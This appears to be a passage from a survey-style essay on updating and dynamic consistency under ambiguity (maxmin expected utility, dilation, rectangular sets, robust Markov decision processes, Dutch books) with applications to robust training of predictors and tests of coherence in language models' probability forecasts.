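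Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint still applies, since a payment she can no longer receive affects her choice. Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, though, this one doesn't require her to know which bets were on offer. She needs to know the payoff she would have had in the other branch, which in a longer problem depends on what she would have done there. The rule therefore suits a run-time agent that evaluates whole policies, like the small agent built by Aryal and colleagues. A warehouse program that updated this way would have to remember, for every distribution in its set, what it would have expected to earn if past weeks had turned out differently.

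### Dilation

New evidence can also make a person less certain whatever it turns out to be. Suppose that a bettor tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, $p$, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Without seeing either, she hears whether the two coins matched. Before she hears, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is exactly one half. If they matched, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac12p}{\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=p,$$

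and if they didn't match, it is $1-p$. Either way, prior-by-prior updating gives her a range from 0.4 to 0.6. Statisticians call this dilation. A bet that pays 10 if the fair coin shows heads was worth 5 to her under MEU, and now it is worth 4, whichever answer she got.

The arithmetic is correct. If the coins matched, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the other one does, so asking whether it landed heads now amounts to asking about a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A Bayesian reasons the same way, but if her average for $p$ is one half, her probability of heads stays at one half. A system that uses a set of distributions could likewise become less certain whether a source of known reliability is right after learning only whether it agreed with a source of unknown reliability.

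Discarding unlikely distributions doesn't help, because the coins match with probability one half whatever $p$ is. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore keeps every $p$, and so do Kovach's rule and Cheng's. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) makes the general point that if every prior gives the data the same probability, the data wouldn't change any weights someone had put on the priors. However, an infra-Bayesian bettor who already held the bet wouldn't value it any less, because she still counts what it would have paid if the answer had been different, and the total, $5p+5(1-p)$, is 5 for every $p$.

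In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, Beissner and Zierhut (2022) study traders who follow the unanimity rule. They prove that only prior-by-prior updating guarantees consistent plans and only maximum likelihood guarantees a property they call ambiguity containment, so no rule guarantees both. Containment is meant to ensure that news creates no new uncertainty, but it can't rule out every case of dilation, since maximum likelihood doesn't prevent dilation in the example with the two coins.

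Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, require that not all news can be bad news, and derive a different rule from this. When evidence splits a group of outcomes whose total probability the bettor knows, she divides that probability equally among them and then applies Bayes' rule. With the two coins, the probability of heads stays at one half. With the urn, red and yellow get a third each, so after "not yellow" black and red have even odds. The drawback is that her answer depends on how she counts outcomes. If she distinguished pale yellow balls from dark yellow ones, red would get a third of the two thirds, and its chance after the news would be 2/5 instead of 1/2.

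### Retraining a robust model on new data

A designer has to choose among these rules whenever she fine-tunes a model trained on the worst case. In the language-model example, the probability that raters favour answer A lay between 0.72 and 0.88. If each distribution in her set treats that rate as a fixed number, prior-by-prior updating will never change it, because a distribution that is certain of 0.72 stays certain after a million labels. She learns more if she holds a set of priors over the rate. Suppose each prior is worth 25 earlier labels, of which between 18 and 22 favoured A, and 72 of 75 new labels favour A.

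*The Price of Relearning* (2026) distinguishes updating each prior in her old set from updating a central estimate and building a new set around it. Her central estimate is now 92 labels in 100, so a new chi-squared ball with the old radius of 0.04 runs from about 0.87 to 0.97.

| Method | Chance that raters favour A | Probability that worst-case training gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Old set, prior by prior | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.90 |
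| Old set, maximum likelihood | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New set around the estimate | 0.87 to 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Single prior in the middle | 0.92 | 0.92 |

(The last column shows the endpoint of the range nearest to one half, as in the original example.) Maximum likelihood produces a more confident model than a designer with a single prior would get, which is odd when the designer chose a set of distributions in order to be careful.

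Whether she should carry the set forward or rebuild it depends on what she was unsure about. If she was unsure of the rate because she had few labels, more labels should narrow the range, as they do under prior-by-prior updating. If she doubts the raters, as Kim and colleagues do, she has reason to rebuild the set. With a fixed radius, the new set will stay about as wide however many labels she collects.

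Designers who fine-tune repeatedly also need to know whether the order of the data matters. Kovach shows that prior-by-prior updating is the only member of his family of updating rules that is sure to give the same result in any order. For example, suppose a coin with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 lands heads once and then tails nine times. A designer who uses maximum likelihood after each toss keeps only 0.6 after the first, so the later tosses cannot change her estimate. If she had used all ten tosses at once, she would have settled on 0.4.

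A designer may instead leave the model's parameters alone and let it read the new labels as part of its input. She then plans its response to every possible set of labels during training. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) considers describing such a plan as applying Bayes' rule to the prior that is worst for her before any data arrive. Here that is the prior with 18 labels in 25 for A, because it makes the raters hardest to predict. After 72 labels in 75 for A, the model would give A a probability of 0.90, the same as the designer who carries her set forward and retrains. But if only 20 of the 75 labels had favoured A, the model would give A 0.38. The designer who retrains would have a range from 0.38 to 0.42 and would choose 0.42, because her worst case is now at the upper end of the range.

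The worst-case prior also isn't a belief she holds independently of the task. It may not be unique, and it changes with the problem, as it did for the minimax estimator of an error rate.

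## Time consistency and rectangular ambiguity sets

A designer may plan a model's response to every possible batch of labels and then, when the labels arrive, retrain it to respond differently than she planned. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

A Bayesian who updates by Bayes' rule avoids this problem because the value she gives a plan in advance is the average of the values she will give it after each possible piece of news, so a step that is best after the news is also best in the plan. Under MEU, the best step after the news can differ from the step in the best plan, because the distribution that is worst for the whole plan need not be worst after a particular piece of news.

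### Three responses to a reversal

Al-Najjar and Weinstein work through the possible responses using the urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones. A bettor can take a free bet that pays 10 on black-or-yellow, or pay a fee of 1 for a more flexible bet. The flexible bet also pays 10 on yellow, but if the ball isn't yellow, she learns this and then puts the 10 on black or on red. If she plans to choose red, she holds a bet on red-or-yellow, which is worth 20/3 minus the fee, or about 5.67, compared with 3.33 for the free bet.

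The trouble comes when she hears "not yellow". If she updates prior by prior, she now values black above red.

A naive bettor doesn't foresee that she will switch to black. She pays the fee of 1, hears the news and switches. She ends up with a bet on black-or-yellow that she could have had for nothing, so she is 1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

A sophisticated bettor foresees the switch and takes the free bet. She wastes nothing, but she settles for 3.33 when the flexible bet would be worth 5.67 if she could trust herself to choose red. She would pay someone to hold her to the plan, or to keep the news from her. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this hard to defend. Commitment makes sense for a smoker who throws away her cigarettes, because she can't reason away her craving, and for a player in a game, because it may change what her opponent does. But the bettor's set of distributions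 is only her own way of thinking about the urn, and she is free to revise it. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Even if so, anyone who accepts the trade-off still needs a reason to think that avoiding unknown odds is worth the loss.

The third response is to choose red because that was the plan. Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule gives the bettor beliefs that justify this choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate a problem with this response using an example in which the bettor can invest 3 to raise the payment on yellow from 0 to 10. She then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses black or red.

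| Plan | Black ball | Red ball | Yellow ball | MEU value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't invest, then black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Don't invest, then red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Invest 3, then black | 7 | −3 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Invest 3, then red | −3 | 7 | 7 | 11/3 |

She invests and plans to choose red. If the investment had cost 4, she would have kept her money and planned to choose black. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she knows the same things about it in both situations, and in both the right colour pays 10 more than the wrong one. Yet she picks red if she paid 3 earlier and black if she never paid. She seems to be letting money already spent affect her choice.

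The payment on yellow changes her choice, as it did under Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. The 3 is not quite the cause, since she would also have planned red if someone had given her that payment for free. Someone who sticks to the plan has to accept that two people with the same knowledge and the same remaining options may rationally choose differently because of something that can no longer happen.

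### Making the set rectangular

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, look for a way to avoid all three responses. They want a chooser who follows MEU at every moment, cares only about what can still happen, and never overturns her plans. They prove that such a chooser must have an ambiguity set with a property called rectangularity and must update it prior by prior.

Any distribution splits into the chances of the next piece of news and the chances of everything else given that news. Take the first part from a distribution $P$ in the set and, for each piece of news $E$, the second part from any distribution $Q_E$ in the set, which may differ from one $E$ to another. Together they make a new distribution,

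$$R(\omega)=P(E)\,Q_E(\omega\mid E)\quad\text{for each outcome }\omega\text{ in }E.$$

The set is rectangular if it contains every $R$ that can be put together like this. A set with only one distribution is always rectangular. For a larger rectangular set, the worst-case value of a bet $f$ can be worked out backwards:

$$\min_{P}\mathbb{E}_P[f]=\min_{P}\sum_E P(E)\,\min_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[f\mid E].$$

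When the ambiguity set is rectangular, a decision maker can calculate a plan's value before the news from the values she will assign after it, as a Bayesian can. Choosing what looks best after the news therefore can't make the plan worse as she judged it beforehand.

Most ambiguity sets are not rectangular, and enlarging a set to make it rectangular has a drawback. Suppose someone will flip a coin twice. The chance of heads is the same both times and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 1 if the flips differ.

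| Chance of heads on flip 1 | On flip 2 after heads | On flip 2 after tails | Chance that the flips differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

With a shared bias, the worst case is 0.48. The last row describes a coin that favours heads after heads and tails after tails. The original set excludes this coin, but the rectangular set has to include it, because each part of the coin's distribution comes from some distribution in the original set. Including it lowers the worst case to 0.40.

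With the original set, the bettor reverses her choice. Offered a sure 0.45 before the first flip, she keeps the bet, which she values at 0.48. After the first flip, whichever way it lands, the chance that the second differs could be as low as 0.4, so she takes the 0.45. With the rectangular set, she takes the 0.45 at the start, because her first valuation is now as low as her second. Enlarging a set never raises a valuation, so this kind of consistency always comes from more pessimism in advance.

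Making the set rectangular doesn't change the worst case if the same distribution is worst at every step. A bet that pays only on two heads has a worst case of 0.16 with either set, since a bias of 0.4 is the worst both times. The worst case changes when the worst bias depends on what has happened so far. Even two different coins, each with its own fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6, would land differently at least 48 percent of the time. For that figure to fall to 40 percent, someone has to pick the second coin after seeing how the first one landed. In the companion article *IID*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) count it as a strength of their model that it can separate experiments that are identical from ones that a person merely can't tell apart. A bettor who knows that she is watching one coin doesn't need a model that lets the bias change between tosses.

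The freedom can also make past observations useless. Suppose she may watch 1,000 flips and then pay 45 cents for a chance to win a dollar by calling the next one. With a fixed bias, calling whichever side has come up more often wins at least half the time, so the bet is worth taking. If she enlarges the set, the next flip may be biased against her call whatever she has seen, so she declines. She would do better to start with a set of priors over the bias. The range of probabilities for the next flip then narrows as she sees more flips, and a rectangular set built from those ranges narrows too.

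### The urn again

Epstein and Schneider test their remedy on Ellsberg's urn and report that it fails there. Suppose again that the bettor will hear whether the ball is yellow. The smallest rectangular set that contains her original one changes the values of the four bets:

| Bet | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| on black | 10/3 | 10/9 |
| on red | 0 | 0 |
| on black or yellow | 10/3 | 10/3 |
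| on red or yellow | 20/3 | 0 |

She now prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, the opposite of the usual choice, because of the new distributions. One of them combines the chance of "not yellow" from an urn with no yellow balls, which is 1, with the chance of black given "not yellow" from an urn with no red balls, which is also 1. Under this distribution, every ball is black. She knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black, yet the enlarged set lets the chance of black run from 1/9 to 1. The usual choice also flips with a less extreme starting set, such as Epstein and Schneider's, where the chance of the doubtful colour runs only from one sixth to one half.

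Rectangularity also depends on the order in which news arrives. If the bettor will hear whether the ball is black, her original set is already rectangular. So two people who know the same things about the same urn value a bet on black at 10/3 and 10/9 because they will hear different reports halfway through. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to a theory that works only for some kinds of news. Enlarging the set to make it rectangular answers that objection, since the theory then applies to any schedule of news, but the bettor's valuations no longer reflect facts that she can check by counting balls.

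Epstein and Schneider conclude that consistency is "problematic in some settings" and defend it in others. They think it suits cases where a person naturally reasons one step ahead. In their example, a quantity moves up or down by one in each period, and she knows only a range for its chance of rising. If the same range applies afresh in each period, her set is rectangular from the start. They also separate the distributions that a person thinks possible from the set that represents her choices, which already reflects her reasoning backwards from the end. A relative-entropy ball around a reference model is not rectangular, but they would let her keep it as her view of the world and use the smallest rectangular set containing it to decide. They know of no intuitive choice that this would overturn, but admit that they can't prove there is none. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*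 (2023) extends the condition to rules other than MEU by relating a plan's value in advance to the value found by working backwards.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers ran into the same condition while designing agents that act step by step. In a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. It tries to maximize its expected total reward, discounted by a factor $\gamma<1$ per step. In a robust version, the designer replaces the transition probabilities with an ambiguity set and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected total over that set.

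The most common assumption is $(s,a)$-rectangularity. The ambiguity set contains a separate set $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ of next-state distributions for each state and action, and any choice from one may go with any choice from another. The best worst-case total $V(s)$ from each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\,\mathcal{U}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

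*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) describes the robust Bellman equation as a game in which the agent picks an action, then nature sees the action and picks the next-state distribution. With discounting, the equation has one solution, and a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the value it gives for every starting state.

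A weaker form, $s$-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but requires one choice to cover all the actions there. The difference matters in an introductory example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). One action leads to a good state with probability $p$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to a bad state. A second action reverses these probabilities. If nature can pick $p$ separately for each action, the agent is guaranteed only a 40 percent chance of reaching the good state. If the same $p$ must apply to both actions, the agent can choose between them with a fair coin and reach the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, as with the hedge that Raiffa proposed for Ellsberg's urn.

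Grand-Clément treats rectangularity as a minimal assumption for two properties. The first is the dynamic programming principle, which lets a designer solve a long problem by working backwards through short ones. The second is the existence of a uniformly optimal policy, a single policy that is best from every starting state. He compares uniform optimality to subgame perfection in game theory, which requires a player's strategy to be good even in parts of the game she doesn't expect to reach. Uniform optimality is close to what economists mean by dynamic consistency, since an agent with such a policy has no reason to want a different one, whatever state it reaches.

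The drawback carries over as well. For the program that orders a warehouse's stock, the state is the stock on the shelves. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set allows demand to be weak whenever the shelves are full and strong whenever they are empty. If customers can't see the shelves, demand can't depend on the stock in this way, and the program is preparing for a dependence that doesn't exist. The optimal policy also depends only on the current state, so the program never learns from sales unless the designer shrinks the set as they come in.

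### Choosing before the data or after them

Statisticians who work with a set of priors face the same choice. Under the ex ante criterion, a form of Wald's minimax, they choose a whole procedure before seeing the data, minimizing its worst expected loss over the set. Under the conditional criterion, they see the data first, update every prior, and choose the action with the lowest worst expected loss over the updated set.

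*Partially Identified Ambiguity* compares them using the example of a policy maker who may approve a policy for one population after a study of another. The effect in the study population is −2 (the bad case) or 2 (the good case), with equal chances, and the effect in her own population is within 1 of that. She also believes that the average effect in her own population is zero, so under each of her priors the expected effect is $-t$ in the bad case and $t$ in the good case, for some $t$ between 1 and 3. Her loss is minus the effect if she approves the policy and zero if she rejects it.

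Suppose she must commit to always approving or always rejecting. Under every prior in her set, approving has an expected loss of exactly zero, so by the ex ante criterion the two are equally good. Now let her value approval separately after each possible result of a study that identifies the right case 80 percent of the time:

| Study's result | Worst prior | Expected effect | Loss from approving |
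|---|---|---|---|
| Bad case | $t=3$ | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Good case | $t=1$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average of the two | | −0.6 | 0.6 |

She rejects the policy under the conditional criterion, although none of her priors gives it a negative average effect. If the study is right with probability $p$, the average loss is $2p-1$, so a more accurate study makes approval look worse. The conditional criterion is equivalent to applying the ex ante criterion to the smallest rectangular set that contains her priors. That set includes a prior that matches the $t=3$ prior after one result and the $t=1$ prior after the other.

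The paper takes the ex ante criterion as the benchmark and accepts the conditional one, which is usually easier to compute, only when two conditions hold. The person must have a single prior over everything the data can reveal, so that her doubts concern only what the data can't reveal, and no restriction may tie her doubts about one case to her doubts about another. The belief that the average effect is zero is such a restriction, and without it the conditional criterion would add no new priors.

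The developer who fine-tunes a language model on raters' labels can use this to choose a criterion. More labels will show her how raters judge, but never how much their judgments differ from those of the model's eventual users. If she is uncertain only about that difference, she can wait for the labels and then take the worst case over the possible differences. If she is also unsure how raters judge because she has few labels, her priors give different probabilities to the labels themselves, and the paper's defence of the conditional criterion doesn't apply.

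### What DRO does

DRO is conditional with respect to the training data, because the designer chooses the ball of distributions after seeing the sample. It is ex ante with respect to the inputs the model receives later, because training fixes the model's output for every input before any of them arrives.

Whether the designer would still choose those answers after seeing the prompt depends on the shape of the set. Kim and colleagues put a separate ball on the labels for each pair of answers, which makes their set rectangular when the prompt arrives first and the label follows. If the model is flexible enough to treat each pair separately, training on the total loss also gives each pair the answer that is best for it in the worst case. If the designer instead draws one ball around prompts and labels together, the worst distribution can concentrate all of its allowed deviation on a few prompts.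 The model's answer to one prompt then depends on how badly it does on the others, and may not be the answer she would choose once that prompt had arrived. The trained predictor still gives the planned answer, because it does not re-optimize after seeing the prompt.

A designer who retrains a model on new data is time-inconsistent if she had already decided what she would do after exactly those data and now does something else. Changing the parameters is not inconsistent in itself, since a Bayesian does so too. Inconsistency is likely if she evaluates a year's plan as though one unknown distribution will hold all year, but then draws a new ambiguity ball of the same radius every month. Together, the monthly balls amount to a rectangular set, in which the worst distribution can change from month to month in response to what has happened. To be consistent, she would have to evaluate the year's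 plan against that larger set too.

A reversal does harm when an earlier step relied on the later one. Suppose she pays for a tool that will let her switch to a bolder model if the new labels are favourable. They are, but when she draws a new ball around them, the cautious model again has the better worst case. Like the naive bettor with her fee, she has paid for an option she was never going to use. If she bought nothing in advance because of the plan, the reversal means only that her two calculations used different sets.

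### Computation or rationality

In the literature on robust decision processes, the usual reason for assuming rectangularity is computational. Grand-Clément introduces it as the assumption that allows optimal policies to be found efficiently, by adapting the classical algorithms for Markov decision processes. That reason is enough for a designer who treats her objective instrumentally. The enlarged set contains the original one, so a guarantee over the enlarged set also holds over the original, and 0.40 is a valid but loose lower bound on the value of a bet whose worst case is 0.48. The drawback is that a policy chosen with the enlarged set may sell that bet for 0.45, which is less than its worst case over the original set.

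Economists have argued that rationality requires rectangularity. Epstein and Schneider defend it by analogy with the Bayesian case for Bayes' rule. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) starts from two linked rankings, like those Gilboa and his co-authors used to derive MEU from unanimity and caution. It derives maxmin choice over the smallest rectangular set containing the original distributions. On this account, the axioms imply the extra distributions, so they are not added for convenience.

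The argument depends on the step from unanimity to the worst case. Under the unanimity rule alone, prior-by-prior updating keeps plans consistent without a rectangular set, as Beissner and Zierhut showed for their traders. A person who adds caution, which turns her incomplete ranking into MEU, must also enlarge her set to stay consistent for every bet. For the urn, that means giving weight to an urn full of black balls after she has counted 40. It is hard to see this as a more rational response to missing information, since she never lacked the information about the black balls.

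A designer who uses a rectangular set for computation can correct part of the distortion this causes. If the problem is small enough, she can take the resulting policy, recompute its worst case over the set she believes in, and report that figure to anyone who needs a guarantee.

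## Sure loss and bets against a trained predictor

The naive bettor who pays a fee at Ellsberg's urn and then abandons her plan ends up worse off whichever colour is drawn. Since the 1920s, philosophers and statisticians have used guaranteed losses like this to argue that a rational person assigns a single probability to each event. If that argument works against maxmin choice, a worst-case objective might leave a designer, or the predictor she trains, open to exploitation.

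### The argument for a single probability

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The Dutch-book argument assumes that someone who gives the event a probability of 0.6 will buy the ticket for 0.6 or less and sell it for 0.6 or more. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of a person who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.10. Only one ticket pays 1, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens.

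In the 1930s, the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can do this to anyone whose numbers don't fit a probability distribution, and to nobody whose numbers do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn his theorem into a measurement. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, the bookmaker chooses stakes $b_i$, which are negative when he bets against an event, to reach

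$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\big(1_i(\omega)-p_i\big),$$

where $1_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. This is the largest profit he can guarantee per unit staked. It is also the distance from the stated numbers to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the number that has to move furthest. In the example both are 0.05, since 0.55 and 0.45 would be coherent.

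The sure-loss argument assumes that a person has one price at which she will both buy and sell. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 pioneered deriving probabilities from choices, imposed expected utility on his agents from the start. A maxmin bettor doesn't accept that assumption.

### Two prices instead of one

Suppose her set puts a coin's chance of heads anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. She will pay at most 0.1 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, its lowest expected payoff, and she won't sell one for less than 0.8, its highest. For a ticket on tails, her buying and selling prices are 0.2 and 0.9. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects at most 0.30 and pays out 1. If he buys both from her, he pays at least 1.70 and receives 1.

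This protection is general. Every bet that she accepts on its own merits has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in her set. The total of those bets does too, so it can't lose money in every outcome.

The statistician Peter Walley built a theory of such paired prices in 1991. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates his result that the prices avoid sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every bet an expected value between its two prices. Walley's notion of coherence also requires that no price be looser than the others imply. Buying heads at 0.1 has the same payoffs as selling tails at 0.9, so someone who is willing to buy heads at 0.1 but demands 0.95 for tails is incoherent, though nobody can make a guaranteed profit from it. MEU prices are always coherent, because they are the lowest and highest expectations over a single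 set of distributions.

MEU also blocks the simplest money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will therefore pay for a series of trades that leaves her with the option she started with. MEU gives every option a single value, so its user's preferences contain no such cycle.

### Refusing a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga found a weakness that involves no loss. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, offers two bets, one immediately after the other, to someone who knows that both are coming and learns nothing in between. For the coin above, they are:

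| | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 | −5 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Suppose bet A wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, while bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. A maxmin bettor whose probabilities for heads range from below 0.4 to above 0.6 refuses both if she judges each bet by itself, so she misses that gain. A Bayesian takes A if her probability of heads is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so she always takes at least one. Elga thinks any perfectly rational person would.

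Two years later, he withdrew the charge against maxmin choosers who look ahead (Elga 2012, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*). Such a bettor knows that if she holds A, she will want B too, since B raises her lowest expected payoff from −5 to 5. She also knows that if she refuses A, she will refuse B and end up with nothing. So she takes A and then B. Elga adds that the same foresight will sometimes lead her to pay to avoid information, as it would at the urn.

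However, she needs to know which offers are coming. If she thinks B will follow A with probability $u$, then A is worth $-5+10u$ to her. She refuses it when $u$ is below one half, and then refuses B too if it is offered. A Bayesian doesn't need to forecast later offers to avoid refusing both, because two bets that together guarantee a gain can't both have a negative expected value under one distribution. I think this is what remains of Elga's objection, and it matters to anyone who receives offers without warning.

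Other replies try to make a bettor's later choice fit her earlier one. Once she has refused A, she might drop the distributions that would have favoured it, which leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes B attractive. Elga answers that by the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make her more confident that it will rain. She might instead plan to accept B, but then she must accept it if she refused A and may refuse it if she was never offered A, although her money and evidence are the same in both cases. Hanany and Klibanoff's updating rule faces the same objection.

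Some philosophers don't accept Elga's standard. Isaac Levi had already held that a rational person may refuse both bets. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of choices.

### Paying twice for the same bet

If news arrives between the trades, a bookmaker can make the bettor lose money for certain, not just miss a gain. Suppose she owns the bet on black-or-yellow at the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones, and values it at 10/3. He offers to swap it for the bet on red-or-yellow for a fee of 3. She values the new bet at 20/3, so she accepts.

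Someone then draws a ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. If she updates prior by prior, her bet on red is now worth 0 to her and a bet on black is worth 10/3, so she pays another 3 to swap. She now holds the bet she started with and has paid 6 in total. If the ball had been yellow, she would have paid 3 and won 10, which her original bet would also have won.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a bettor who ends up like this should be very embarrassed. How much she can lose depends on the width of her set. If she is sure that the urn holds between 36 and 48 red balls, the bookmaker has to start her with the bet on red. He can charge her up to 0.33 to exchange it for black and, after she learns that the ball is not yellow, up to 0.19 to change it back.

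The philosopher Rabinowicz requires that the bookmaker in such arguments know no more than the bettor. That condition holds here, because the bookmaker needs to know how the bettor updates but nothing about the urn. The sure loss is therefore a genuine failure of a maxmin bettor who updates this way and doesn't look ahead.

A sophisticated bettor foresees the second trade, so she refuses the first. Gustafsson argues that some money pumps work even against people who use foresight, but the standard ones exploit cyclic preferences, which this bettor doesn't have. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the theorem usually used to derive expected utility includes nothing about exploitation. Anyone who wants to show that breaking an axiom costs money therefore has to describe the trades and say what the agent foresees.

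### A predictor that answers 0.4

Suppose that a designer knows only that an event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and trains a model to minimize its worst-case log loss. As in the example of the raters' labels, the best output is the end of the range nearest to one half, which here is 0.4.

The finished model assigns probability 0.4 to the event and 0.6 to its opposite. These sum to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The buying and selling prices are also the same. A program that maximized expected payoff with the model's probability would value Elga's bet A at 5 and take it.

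A bettor who knows the true rate can still profit. If the true rate is 0.3 and the model's owner buys tickets at 0.4, the bettor gains 0.1 on average for each ticket he sells him. He loses 0.6 on any single ticket with probability 0.3, but over 100 independent tickets he expects to gain 10 and has about a 1 percent chance of losing money overall. His advantage comes from knowing the true rate, which Rabinowicz's condition excludes, and a Bayesian who believed 0.4 would lose just as much to him. Coherent beliefs can be wrong, and Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

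### Answers trained separately

The owner can face a sure loss if he trades on several worst-case answers from separate training runs. Suppose one team estimates the highest plausible chance of the event, 0.4, and another the highest plausible chance of its opposite, 0.8. If the owner buys a ticket on each at these prices, he pays a bookmaker 1.20 and gets back 1 whatever happens. A maxmin bettor would sell at these prices but not buy at them, and an owner who does the same collects 1.20 and pays out 1.

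Worst-case log loss can cause the same trouble without anyone choosing an upper bound. If exactly one of three outcomes will happen, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, then three models, each trained with this loss to predict whether a different outcome happens, all output 0.4.

The trouble can also arise over time. Suppose an event has a known chance of 0.3, and an unrelated coin has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The model is told only whether the two "matched", meaning that either both the event and heads occurred or neither did. After either message, the chance of the event lies between 0.22 and 0.39, which is a case of dilation. If the designer takes the worst case separately for each message, the model gives 0.39 in both cases. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket on the event from the owner at 0.30 beforehand and sell it back at 0.39 whatever the message.

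| Questions | Each answer trained alone | Bookmaker's sure profit | One model, worst case of total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.4 and 0.8 (upper bounds) | 0.20 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Three outcomes | 0.4 each | 0.20 | 1/3 each |
| An event before and after a message | 0.30, then 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.30, then 0.30 |

The answers in the last column are coherent because, when the ambiguity set is convex, the model that minimizes worst-case total log loss reproduces a single distribution from the set.

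Ordinary training, which doesn't minimize a worst case, can also produce prices that allow a sure loss. Dragonevskiy imagines a text corpus by two equally common authors, one of whom asserts a claim that the other denies. If one style of question goes with the first author 70 percent of the time and another style does so 30 percent of the time, a model that fits the corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 makes 0.4 for certain.

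### Who can lose

The owner of a trained predictor faces a sure loss only if he buys and sells bets at prices set by its answers and no single probability distribution fits those answers. He can make the answers consistent, for instance by training them together, and still keep a worst-case objective.

A designer who picks one model from a list makes a single choice, so a bookmaker has no second trade to combine with it to guarantee her a loss. She could still miss a sure gain if she approves products one at a time by their worst-case profit and rejects two that would together have been profitable in every case. She can avoid this by evaluating the two together.

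The argument is strongest against an agent that makes decisions at run time. A warehouse program that keeps a set of demand distributions might refuse a shipment of umbrellas and then a shipment of sunscreen, because each loses money in one kind of weather, although the two together would have made a profit in any weather. If it also updates prior by prior and doesn't anticipate its own later choices, a supplier who understands the program can charge it for swapping stock and again for swapping back. Its designer therefore has to decide which set it uses, how it updates and how far it looks ahead.

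### Tests on language models

Developers increasingly deploy language models, which are trained predictors, as agents that make choices, so researchers have begun to look for such failures in them. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models about the next day's return on a stock, and asked 14 related questions in separate sessions. In one forecast, the chance of a return in a lower band was 0.4000, in the band above it 0.3833, and in the two together 0.8167. The first two chances add up to only 0.7833, so a trader could have bought bets on the separate bands and sold a bet on the combined band at a certain profit. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

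Most of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence disappeared when it was given all 14 questions at once. The incoherence increased when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical across five runs.

Filbry and colleagues found the same dependence on context with questions about future events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they were asked in a single dialogue, the figure fell to one in ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the forecasts of any next-word predictor must be incoherent. Even if he is right, these results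 suggest that a bookmaker gains little when a capable model can see the related questions together.

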